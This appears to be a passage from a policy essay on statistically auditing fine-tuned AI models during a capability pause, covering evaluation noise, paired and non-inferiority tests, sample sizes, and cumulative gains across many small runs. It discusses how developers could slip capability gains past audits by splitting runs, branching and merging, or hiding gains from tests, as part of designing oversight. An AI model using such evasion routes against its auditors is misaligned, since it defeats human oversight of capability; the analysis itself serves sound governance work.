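A test contains a few hundred of the many tasks an evaluator could have written, and an equally good selection would give a somewhat different score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact tasks in a test, called benchmark accuracy, from its accuracy on all tasks of that kind, called generalized accuracy. A pause limits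 hacking ability in general, so the audit needs generalized accuracy, which has wider error bars. NIST's summary of the guidance, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Models' outputs are also partly random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two settings for randomness. They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, and the best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, comparing one run of a model with one run of an identical copy will show a gain of more than two points about one time in six.

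Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not reduce the noise. Rounding differences between runs remain, and a small early difference can lead an agent to a completely different solution. In one harness, zero temperature also cut a model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an auditor who used it could miss real ability.

Short tests are much noisier. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this test and found spreads of up to 15 points.

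The scoring software can also affect the result. In the same study, a small model related to s1 scored 22.2% on AIME in one testing framework and 17.7% in another, while a second model scored 26.6% in both. Frameworks differ in how they word the prompt, run the model and extract its answer.

The computer that an agent uses to write and run programs can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. The model scored six points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Tripling the strict limits mainly prevented crashes and didn't significantly change the score. With even looser limits, the model could use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only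 1.5 points. A fine-tuning run that taught a model to rely on large libraries could therefore raise its score on a computer with ample resources but lower it on one with strict limits.

Even ordinary mathematics scores can depend on hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to eight points on AIME, even after averaging several runs. Infrastructure problems can also prevent tasks from running. According to Epoch AI, they limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If an audit lost 23 tasks for only one model and counted them as failures, that model's score could fall by 4.6 points. The evaluator should exclude such tasks from both models' scores.

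Training is partly random, because a number called the seed determines the order of the training data and some of the starting values. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller spread, from 67.2% to 69.2%, when only the last stage of training varied. On older language tests, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a variance of up to 18.2 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

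An audit measures one particular checkpoint, so variation between training seeds doesn't make it less accurate. If a lucky seed makes that checkpoint eight points better, the gain is real. But an auditor can't assume that a run will be harmless because another run that differed only in its seed passed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that reliably detecting a difference of 3.2 points between two training methods would take about 40 runs of each. No developer will repeat a frontier run 40 times, so every checkpoint needs its own test.

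| Source of noise | Do more tasks reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Giving both models the same tasks |
| Sampling of answers | Yes | Several attempts at each task |
| Grading | Only random mistakes | One grading method, with graders who don't know which model they are marking |
| Infrastructure | Not if it affects the whole test | Alternating the two models on the same machines, over several days |
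| Training seed | No | A separate audit of every checkpoint |

### Comparing the models task by task

When both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare their results task by task. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, add nothing to the difference. Let b be the share of tasks that only the tuned model solves, and c the share that only the parent solves. Then

gain: g = b − c

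share of tasks whose result changes: d = b + c

Score each task +1 if only the tuned model solves it, −1 if only the parent does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is g. Their squares are all 1 or 0, so the average square is d, and the variance is d − g². The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured gain, is therefore

standard error = √((d − g²) / n)

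where n is the number of tasks. When the gain is close to zero, g² is negligible and this simplifies to √(d / n).

For example, if only the tuned model solves 15 of 200 tasks and only the parent solves another 15, then d is 0.15 and the standard error is √(0.15 / 200), or 2.7 percentage points. If each model had attempted a separate set of 200 tasks and scored about 50%, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 5 points. Reducing it to 2.7 points would take more than three times as many tasks per model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired method whenever two models have taken the same test.

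The method only works if the evaluator records results so that the two models can be compared task by task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 results for each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it had to compare the averages of three runs, which is much weaker evidence.

The evaluator also needs an estimate of d to plan the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests the variance of the difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. That means d is typically about 0.25 at 50% accuracy and about 0.15 at roughly 18% or 82%.

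A parent and its tuned version may agree more often than unrelated models, but random sampling limits their agreement. An unchanged model with a 50% chance of solving a task will get different results on two attempts half the time. So the tasks best suited to showing a gain, those the parent solves about half the time, are also the noisiest. Testing the parent twice before the audit gives the evaluator a minimum value of d to plan for.

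Random grading mistakes also increase d. If graders misjudge 3% of answers, a true d of 0.15 becomes about 0.19, and the evaluator needs 27% more tasks for the same precision.

### Repeated attempts

Letting each model attempt every task several times reduces the noise from sampling, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. For K attempts per task, Miller gives the variance of the measured gain as

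variance = (ω² + σ₁² / K + σ₂² / K) / n

Here ω² is how much the true gain varies from task to task, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average random variation in the parent's and the tuned model's results on a single task. With one attempt and no overall gain, the part in brackets equals d.

Suppose d is 0.15, ω² is 0.03, and each model's sampling contributes 0.06. The table shows how many tasks would give a standard error of 0.8 points.

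| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Total attempts by each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,320 | 2,320 |
| 5 | 830 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 650 | 6,500 |

More attempts reduce the number of tasks needed but require more computation. This tradeoff is worthwhile if tasks are expensive to write or must stay private. Even with unlimited attempts, though, this test would need about 460 tasks.

In one of Miller's examples, making ten attempts at a 198-question test instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. A calculation error makes both figures slightly too high, and the stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8.

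Repeated attempts can help more when the models are closely related. For two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much noise as sampling the models' outputs. An audit also compares closely related models, so repeated attempts should often be worthwhile.

### Related tasks

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent. But a hacking test might have 200 tasks based on only 20 programs, ten for each. If fine-tuning teaches the model about one of those programs, the ten results for that program may change together. Counting them as ten independent results would make the measurement look more precise than it is.

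The remedy is to add up the results within each group, or cluster, before calculating the error:

standard error = (1 / n) × √(sum over clusters of S²)

The evaluator subtracts the average gain from each task's score of +1, 0 or −1, and S is the sum of these differences within one cluster. If results for the same program have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in this example rises from 2.7 to 5.3 points, and the 200 tasks give only as much precision as about 54 independent tasks.

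Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each reading passage. It almost doubled the error on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Evaluators should therefore report the number of clusters as well as the number of tasks, and should prefer adding tasks about new programs to adding more tasks about the same programs.

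Keller and colleagues show an alternative, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the AI models' abilities and the difficulty of each question together. In NIST's trial with 22 AI models, this method often gave narrower error bars and could also help expose faulty questions. But it requires more assumptions about the data, which a developer who disliked a verdict could dispute. Parties that want to use it should agree on its exact form before the run.

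### Why "no significant gain" is the wrong rule

A natural rule would be to pass the tuned model unless its gain is statistically significant. With a one-sided 95% test, the evaluator would object only if the measured gain exceeded 1.645 standard errors. An unchanged model would then pass 95% of the time.

But this rule also passes many models that have improved. With 200 tasks and a d of 0.15, 1.645 standard errors is 4.5 points. If the true gain is four points, the measured gain will fall below that limit about 57% of the time, so a run with twice the gain permitted by a two-point margin would usually pass. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) notes, in comparing two audio models, that a non-significant difference doesn't prove that models are equivalent.

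The rule also rewards poor tests, because a test with fewer tasks has a higher limit. With 50 tasks instead of 200, the limit would rise from 4.5 to 9 points. The EU Code's undefined "negligible" margin of error has the same weakness.

In a real example, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested STILL-3, a small model that other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, STILL-3 averaged 34.7% and the distilled model 28.7%. They concluded that STILL-3 had not improved significantly on it. That was reasonable caution about a training method, especially since the gain on the 2025 problems was only 1.7 points.

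An auditor with a two-point margin couldn't pass STILL-3 on this evidence. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the true gain on the 2024 problems could plausibly be almost ten points. Using only 30 problems adds more uncertainty.

### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any difference is smaller than a chosen margin. In an audit, the unwanted difference is an increase in capability, so the evaluator assumes that the gain is at least as large as the margin until the results show otherwise. The run passes only if

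measured gain + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left side is the upper confidence bound, the largest gain reasonably compatible with the results. If the true gain equals the margin, the run has a 5% chance of passing, and a larger gain makes passing less likely. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes the test as a one-sided form of the equivalence test, which sets limits in both directions. An audit needs only the upper limit because a pause doesn't forbid making a model worse.

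The table shows the chance that a run passes under each of the two rules, for a margin of two points and a d of 0.15.

| True gain | No significant gain, 200 tasks | Non-inferiority, 200 tasks | Non-inferiority, 2,320 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95% | 18% | 80% |
| 2 points | 82% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 points | 57% | 1% | Below 0.01% |

Under the non-inferiority rule with 200 tasks, a model with a four-point gain almost never passes, but most unchanged models fail too. The upper bound is 4.5 points above the measured gain, so the tuned model has to score at least 2.5 points below its parent to pass. With fewer than about 1,015 tasks, a tuned model would fail even if its score matched its parent's.

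Such a model has not necessarily failed, because under the three verdicts described earlier, a run fails only if the lower confidence bound is also above the margin. With 200 tasks, an unchanged model has an 18% chance of passing, a 1% chance of failing and an 81% chance of an undecided result.

The incentive has also reversed, because a developer who wants a quick pass now benefits from a larger and more precise test.

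With enough tasks, a gain can be statistically significant but still small enough for the run to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a difference of up to ten points between the languages. Four models showed significant differences, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all four met the standard for equivalence. If an auditor with a two-point margin measures a gain of 0.8 points, with an upper bound of 1.5, the run should pass even though the model has probably improved a little.

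The test has this meaning only if nobody adjusts the margin after seeing the results. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) calculated and registered its margin before the experiment. *PRISM* (2026) uses a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, and it properly labels the analysis exploratory.

### How many tasks an audit needs

For an unchanged model to pass 80% of the time, the margin must be at least 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors. The 1.645 protects against passing a run whose gain reaches the margin, and the 0.84 gives the unchanged model its 80% chance. Rearranging gives

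n = d × ((1.645 + 0.84) / margin)²

The margin goes into this formula as a fraction, so two points is 0.02. With a d of 0.15, the answer is about 2,320 tasks. Without pairing, two models with 50% accuracy would need about 7,700 tasks each. The requirement falls quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin | d = 0.05 | d = 0.15 | d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 770 tasks | 2,320 | 3,860 |
| 3 points | 340 | 1,030 | 1,720 |
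| 5 points | 120 | 370 | 620 |

These figures assume independent tasks with one attempt each. Many tests in use are much smaller. With a d of 0.15, METR's 228 tasks could support a margin of about 6.4 points, and the 41 scored problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 a margin of about 15 points. Repeated attempts would narrow these margins, but a two-point margin for long autonomous tasks is unrealistic unless evaluators write many more such tasks.

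A low d can mean that the tasks are too easy. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tests for equivalence within two points on 1,037 questions from law-school admission exams, but omits that test for a 77-question exam because the exam is too short. Most of the frontier models scored between 92% and 99%, so few of their results could change. In an audit, an exam that easy would look precise mainly because it had little room to show a gain. The evaluator should choose tasks of suitable difficulty before calculating the sample size.

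Adding tasks also can't remove a difference between machines that affects the whole test. If infrastructure alone gives the measured gain a standard deviation of more than 0.8 points, an unchanged model will pass a two-point margin less than 80% of the time, however many tasks it attempts. Anthropic advises treating differences below three points on coding leaderboards with scepticism until the test configurations match. An audit can reduce this noise because one evaluator controls both tests, and the trials with identical copies described earlier measure what remains.

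### Many domains and many runs

Requiring a run to pass in every domain makes wrong passes less likely but false alarms more likely. A model that has gained too much in hacking has at most a 5% chance of passing. But an unchanged model that has an 80% chance of passing in each of five independent domains has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising its chance of passing all five to 80% would take about 4,220 tasks per domain instead of 2,320.

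The same problem arises over many runs. With about 4,060 tasks, an unchanged model passes a single domain 95% of the time, which is a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless runs is then

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

The auditor should expect two or three false alarms. A company with 300 harmless runs a year would have about 15 in that one domain.

#### Corrections and missed gains

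The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 50 runs at 5%, the auditor would allow each run a rate of 0.1%. If the test stays the same size, the auditor would then have to accept measured gains of up to 1.88 points instead of 1.0. The next table shows how this changes the chance of passing with 4,060 tasks.

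| True gain | Without correction | With Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95% | 99.9% |
| 2 points | 5% | 42% |
| 2.5 points | 0.7% | 15% |
| 3 points | 0.05% | 3% |

The correction almost eliminates false alarms, but a run with a gain of 2.5 points is now more than 20 times as likely to pass. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* uses, misses somewhat fewer real gains. It applies the strictest limit only to the most extreme result and relaxes it step by step for the others. With 50 runs and few real gains, though, the difference is small.

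Both methods suit a researcher who wants to avoid announcing a false discovery. For an auditor, missing a real gain may be worse than delaying a harmless model, so a company that declares more runs shouldn't get a more lenient pass limit. An audit would need about 8,400 tasks per run to reduce false alarms to 0.1% while keeping the original protection against wrong passes.

A planned second round requires less testing. The evaluator starts with 4,060 tasks and, if the run doesn't pass, adds another 4,060 new ones and analyses all the results together. Two chances to pass would raise the risk of wrongly passing a two-point gain from 5% to about 8%, but the evaluator can bring it back to 5% by using 1.875 standard errors instead of 1.645 in both rounds. About 92% of unchanged models then pass in the first round, and more than 99.7% pass by the end of the second. The chance that at least one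 of 50 harmless runs never passes falls from 92% to about 13%, and about four of the 50 need the extra tasks.

The same care applies to testing checkpoints during a run. If the evaluator tests ten checkpoints and stops the run at the first significant gain, the chance of stopping a harmless run is well above 5%. The evaluator should therefore follow up a significant gain with a larger test before anyone abandons the run.

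The total number of alarms is also evidence. If all 50 runs were harmless and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, seven or more alarms would occur only about 1% of the time. An auditor who sees that many should suspect that some of the gains are real, even if no single result is conclusive.

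## Catching gains spread over many small runs

If the audit compares each tuned model only with its parent, a developer can raise a model's ability far past the margin through a series of runs that all pass, because each accepted model becomes the parent for the next run. A company that retrains its model every week to fix small faults may gradually raise the model's ability without noticing, and the rule has to catch that as well as a deliberate scheme.

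### What forty accepted runs can add

The paired test described earlier uses 2,320 tasks and a two-point margin. If 15% of tasks change result between the parent and tuned model, the standard error is 0.8 points, and a run passes if its measured gain is below about 0.68 points. The table assumes that gains add up across runs and that each run gets one round of testing.

| True gain per run | Chance of passing | Total after 40 accepted runs |
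|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | 0 points |
| 0.3 points | 68% | 12 points |
| 0.5 points | 59% | 20 points |
| 1 point | 34% | 40 points |

A run that adds 0.3 points is nearly as likely to pass as one that adds nothing. Forty such runs add twelve points, six times the margin, and the developer would need to declare only about 59 runs to get forty accepted. The test allows this because it is designed to guard against a two-point gain in a single run.

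Larger gains pass the test less often, which limits how fast a model can drift. The average increase per declared run is the gain multiplied by its chance of passing, and with this test it never exceeds about 0.35 points, whatever the size of the gain. In principle, the designer of the rule could therefore limit the number of declared runs. But six runs could push the expected total above two points, so the limit would have to be five, and a company that carries out 300 runs a year couldn't work under it.

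Measuring the total gain directly is much more practical. Suppose the evaluator compares the model after forty runs with the pause-date model, and 30% of tasks change result because so much training separates the two. With the same 2,320 tasks, the standard error is 1.1 points. A gain of twelve points is more than ten standard errors above zero and nine above the margin, so the evaluator would almost certainly detect it.

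### When gains do not add

Repeated training of one kind usually brings diminishing returns. The hypothetical learning curve used earlier, for example, rises from 30% towards a ceiling of 60%. If the developer splits the training into runs of 1,000 processor-hours, the first run adds five points and should fail the audit. After 20,000 hours, each run adds less than 0.25 points. The next twenty runs add 2.7 points in total, compared with 4.6 if each added as much as the first of those twenty. A series of small runs is therefore most likely to keep adding ability if the developer keeps changing the data or the method.

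Gains can also reinforce each other, especially on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model has to get every one right:

| Model | Success on a single step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Pause-date model | 95% | 36% |
| After one run | 96% | 44% |
| After two runs | 97% | 54% |
| After three runs | 98% | 67% |

Over three runs, a test of single steps shows a gain of one point per run, or three in total. On the whole task the model has gained 31 points, and each run adds more than the one before. The effect is usually weaker in real agents because they can sometimes correct a mistake, but an evaluator who measures the total gain only with short tasks could badly underestimate it.

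Some runs mainly recover ability that the model lost in earlier runs, as DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement-learning stage partly did. Such a run would fail a comparison with its parent even if the model ended up no stronger than it was when the pause began. The agreement could make an exception for such a run if it passes a comparison with the pause-date model. The evaluator should first check that the earlier loss was real, because a model that had only learned to refuse more tasks would also appear to recover.

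### Computation adds up too

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. A run of 9 × 10²² FLOP is within that limit, but twelve such runs use a total of 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the treaty would allow for training a new model from scratch. The draft has no clause that requires successive runs to be counted together.

Splitting training into two runs can bring each one within the post-training limit. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and according to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as the pretraining. That is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly over the limit, so two equal runs would each fall within it.

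The draft gives the authorities several ways to notice gains spread over many runs. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side can refuse. The developer must show the coalition's technical body all the training code and data, so inspectors could see that the twelfth run continues the eleventh. The technical body can also pause a whole class of runs and test the resulting models. An inspector might argue that a planned series is a single run, since the draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". But these checks all depend on someone's judgement, and a developer who stayed below the limit in every run could reasonably claim to have followed the rules.

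Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need approval, so no one can block them by refusing it. The hardware limit helps because clusters outside monitored facilities are limited to the computing power of sixteen H100s. A cluster at that limit would need about two years to reach a total of 10²⁴ FLOP, however its owner divided the work into runs.

The agreement already bars countries from breaking up a large group of chips, or rotating chips between sites, to escape monitoring. A similar clause for training could count all computation spent on a model and its ancestors since the agreement took effect. The second run of 9 × 10²² FLOP would then bring the total to 1.8 × 10²³ and need an exemption.

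A lifetime total has drawbacks. A company that spent 10²² FLOP a week on harmless maintenance would use up its allowance in ten weeks. If a model's weights are public, several people may each add a small run without knowing about the others, and nobody has a record of the total. Computation is also a poor predictor of the gain from fine-tuning, so the total works better as a trigger for a thorough capability test than as proof that the model has improved too much.

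### Measuring from a fixed starting point

American regulators of medical devices face much the same problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer can then make minor changes without a new application, and it decides for itself whether a change is large enough to need one. The agency's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, advises manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version the agency last cleared, so that all the small changes made since then count together.

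The FDA's starting point moves whenever it clears a new version of a device, and a new device can qualify by comparison with one that itself qualified by comparison. Critics call the resulting drift "predicate creep", because the older device in the comparison is called the predicate. A moving starting point suits a regulator that wants devices to improve. A pause is supposed to hold capability still, so auditors should measure total gain against the sealed pause-date model until the pause ends, even after a tuned model passes an audit.

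This comparison needs more tasks than a comparison with the parent, because more results change between the two models. If 30% of results change, the evaluator would need about 4,630 tasks to give a model with no total gain an 80% chance of passing a two-point limit. With a three-point limit for the whole series, the evaluator would need about 2,060.

The pause-date model's score is also partly luck. If it were a point too high, every later comparison that reused it would understate the gain by a point. The evaluator should therefore retest the pause-date model from time to time, on new tasks and with the latest harness. Otherwise, improvements from years of better prompts and tools would look like gains from training.

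### Keeping a cumulative allowance

A cumulative allowance limits the total gain of a lineage, meaning the pause-date model and everything descended from it. The limit might be three points in each domain, in addition to the two-point margin for each run. Tracking the total by adding up the measured gains of accepted runs can produce large errors.

Runs pass partly by luck. When the true gain is 0.3 points, only the runs with low measurements pass, and their measured gains average −0.12 points. If every audit tests both models afresh, the account would show a loss of about five points after forty accepted runs, although the model had gained twelve.

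Adding up the upper confidence bounds instead is far too strict. Harmless runs that pass have an average upper bound of about one point, so a three-point allowance would be used up by the third run. The account should therefore record direct comparisons with the pause-date model rather than a sum of separate measurements.

The individual results are still useful if the evaluator includes the runs that didn't pass. In the example, the average measured gain over all 59 declared runs would be about 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.1, which is strong evidence of a steady rise. About 19 would not have passed, compared with an expected 12 if all were harmless. Both checks use results the evaluator already has.

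With a three-point allowance and 2,320 tasks, the chance of passing falls as the total gain rises:

| True total gain since the pause began | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 84% |
| 1 point | 54% |
| 2 points | 22% |
| 3 points | 5% |

In practice, the developer will find it hard to use much more than half of the allowance without extra testing. If honest developers need the full three points, the evaluator should use more tasks instead of loosening the confidence bound.

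A developer that uses up its allowance on commercial improvements in spring may also have none left for a safety fix in autumn. The agreement could reserve part of the allowance for safety work, but the parties would again have to define what counts as safety work. It may be simpler to let the developer return to an earlier checkpoint and recover the allowance it had left at that point.

### Related runs and parallel branches

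An auditor doesn't need to decide whether sequential runs belong together, because the latest model contains the effects of all of them. Parallel runs are harder to audit. A company might train one branch of the pause-date model on hacking and another on AI research, keeping each within its allowance. It could then average the two branches' weights, or train one branch on the other's outputs, and possibly get a model with both gains.

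A merged model should count as a new run, and the evaluator should compare it with the pause-date model, the common ancestor of its branches. Its computation should include every run in its ancestry, counted once, so six branches that each used 9 × 10²² FLOP would give it a total of 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A merged model could gain three points in every domain without exceeding any domain's limit, so the evaluator has to rely on the limit on general ability to catch those gains.

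The company can also leave the branches separate and send each customer's request to whichever branch handles it best. No single checkpoint then has all the gains, but customers still get them, so the evaluator should test the whole service against the pause-date model.

Parallel runs also offer extra chances to pass by luck. If ten versions trained from the same parent all gain exactly as much as the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The agreement should treat parallel runs as repeated attempts at one run and require a stricter result or a second test of the version that passed.

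To apply such a rule, the evaluator has to know which runs are related. US air-permit rules show how difficult this can be. Under the Clean Air Act, a change at a large industrial plant can require a special permit if it significantly increases emissions, which for nitrogen oxides means an increase of 40 tons a year or more. An operator might avoid the permit by dividing one expansion into several projects that each add 30 tons a year.

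The Environmental Protection Agency handles this problem by combining projects that are "substantially related", technically or economically, under an interpretation it issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2018. Being close in time isn't enough on its own, and the agency presumes that projects three or more years apart are unrelated. An AI evaluator could similarly ask whether two runs share data or a purpose, and whether one would have made sense without the other. But a three-year cut-off would be far too long when a company can do hundreds of runs in a year.

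Scher suggests that organisations likely to do forbidden research register their research plans in advance and keep records, such as meeting notes and computing workloads, for inspectors to request. This would supply some of the evidence on whether separate runs belong to one project. A plan that describes eight runs as stages of the same project would be conclusive. Registration mainly prevents accidental violations, but it also leaves a developer who bypasses it with little excuse.

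The Clean Air Act has a simpler rule for places with serious ozone pollution. It adds up a plant's net increases in volatile organic compounds over any five consecutive calendar years and applies a limit of 25 tons to the total. Nobody has to prove that the projects are related. However, old increases drop out of the sum, so a plant that added five tons every year would never exceed the limit, although its emissions would have risen by 50 tons after ten years. A cumulative allowance for AI models should therefore keep counting old gains for as long as the pause lasts.

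### Periodic full evaluations

Comparing every run with the pause-date model in every domain may cost too much, especially if the tests involve long tasks or laboratory trials. The evaluator can run the full comparison periodically and use cheaper tests in between. Anthropic's safety policy used to work somewhat like this, although its tests measured danger rather than compliance with a pause.

According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation, and every three months to monitor improvements from fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late, and it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

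Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was sufficient:

- its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective computation would bring;
- six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

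Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it could not measure the effect of those improvements more precisely. It defined effective compute in terms of pretrained models, so the six-month interval was the main safeguard against accumulated fine-tuning. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the company for promising only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and argues that a firm commitment to assess every six months would have been better.

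A fixed calendar interval between full evaluations can be far too long for an audit. A company that does 300 runs a year completes 150 in six months. If each run added 0.3 points and 68% passed, the model would gain about 31 points before the next full evaluation, assuming that the gains add. The interval should depend on the number of accepted runs and the computation used, with a maximum time between evaluations.

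In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system in a complete rewrite of the policy. It now publishes Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models, and a revision in May refined how it updates them for individual models between reports. According to an unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the new trigger is that if a model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how this affects the risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds that an independent third party reviews a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.

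The new wording might catch a large jump sooner than a six-month timer, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. Both versions compare each model with the last one assessed, so the baseline rises over time. That is reasonable for a company that wants to know when it needs stronger safeguards, but under a pause it would bring back the problem of forty small runs on a larger scale.

Full evaluations catch accumulated gains well. If ten accepted runs have added 0.3 points each, the resulting model has only a 0.2% chance of passing a comparison with the pause-date model on 4,630 tasks with a two-point limit. But by the time the evaluator finds out, the company has already used the model, perhaps for months, and may have trained other models on its outputs. Going back to the pause-date model would undo every safety fix made since. The evaluator should therefore keep a sealed copy of each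 accepted checkpoint, so that the company can return to the latest one that still passes. Because testing many checkpoints makes it more likely that one passes by luck, the chosen checkpoint should have to pass a second test on new tasks.

### Selecting runs at random

Random selection stretches the budget for expensive tests between full evaluations. Suppose the evaluator picks one run in five, and the test has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it fails 60% of the runs that really are over the limit. Each such run then has a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance of being caught. Over ten of them, the chance of catching at least one is

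1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72%

The result depends heavily on how many runs break the limit and on the share tested:

| Runs over the limit | One run in five tested | Two runs in five tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 24% |
| 3 | 32% | 56% |
| 10 | 72% | 94% |
| 20 | 92% | More than 99% |

Raising the tests' sensitivity from 60% to 90% would also increase the chance of catching at least one of ten runs, from 72% to 86%. Doubling the share of runs tested would increase it somewhat more.

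The 72% assumes that the test's misses are independent. If the developer has found a way to hide a gain from the test, the same method may work every time. In the extreme case, the test catches either every over-limit run it examines or none of them. The evaluator has an 89% chance of picking at least one of the ten over-limit runs, and the test has a 60% chance of working, so the chance of catching any is 54%. Using different kinds of test on different runs makes it less likely that one method will hide every gain.

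Testing randomly selected runs would almost never catch the forty small ones. With the 2,320-task test, a run needs a true gain of about 3.5 points to have a 60% chance of clearly failing, and a run that adds 0.3 points has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Random selection therefore only supplements the comparison with the pause-date model. It helps mainly against a developer who hopes that a few large gains will escape notice.

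The developer must not be able to predict which runs will be tested. The evaluator should draw them after training has finished and before anyone uses the model, so that the developer can't prepare a special version for the test. To prevent either side from rigging the draw, each can choose a secret number and give the other a hash of it. They then reveal both numbers and use the sum to select the runs. Runs with an obvious risk, such as reinforcement learning on hacking, should always get the full test instead of entering the draw.

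A developer that repeatedly exceeds the limit will, on average, get through about seven such runs before the evaluator catches one. If the only penalty is losing that run, the developer keeps the gains from the others. A failed random test should therefore trigger full tests of all the untested runs in the same lineage, and the developer should go back to the last fully tested checkpoint until those tests are complete.
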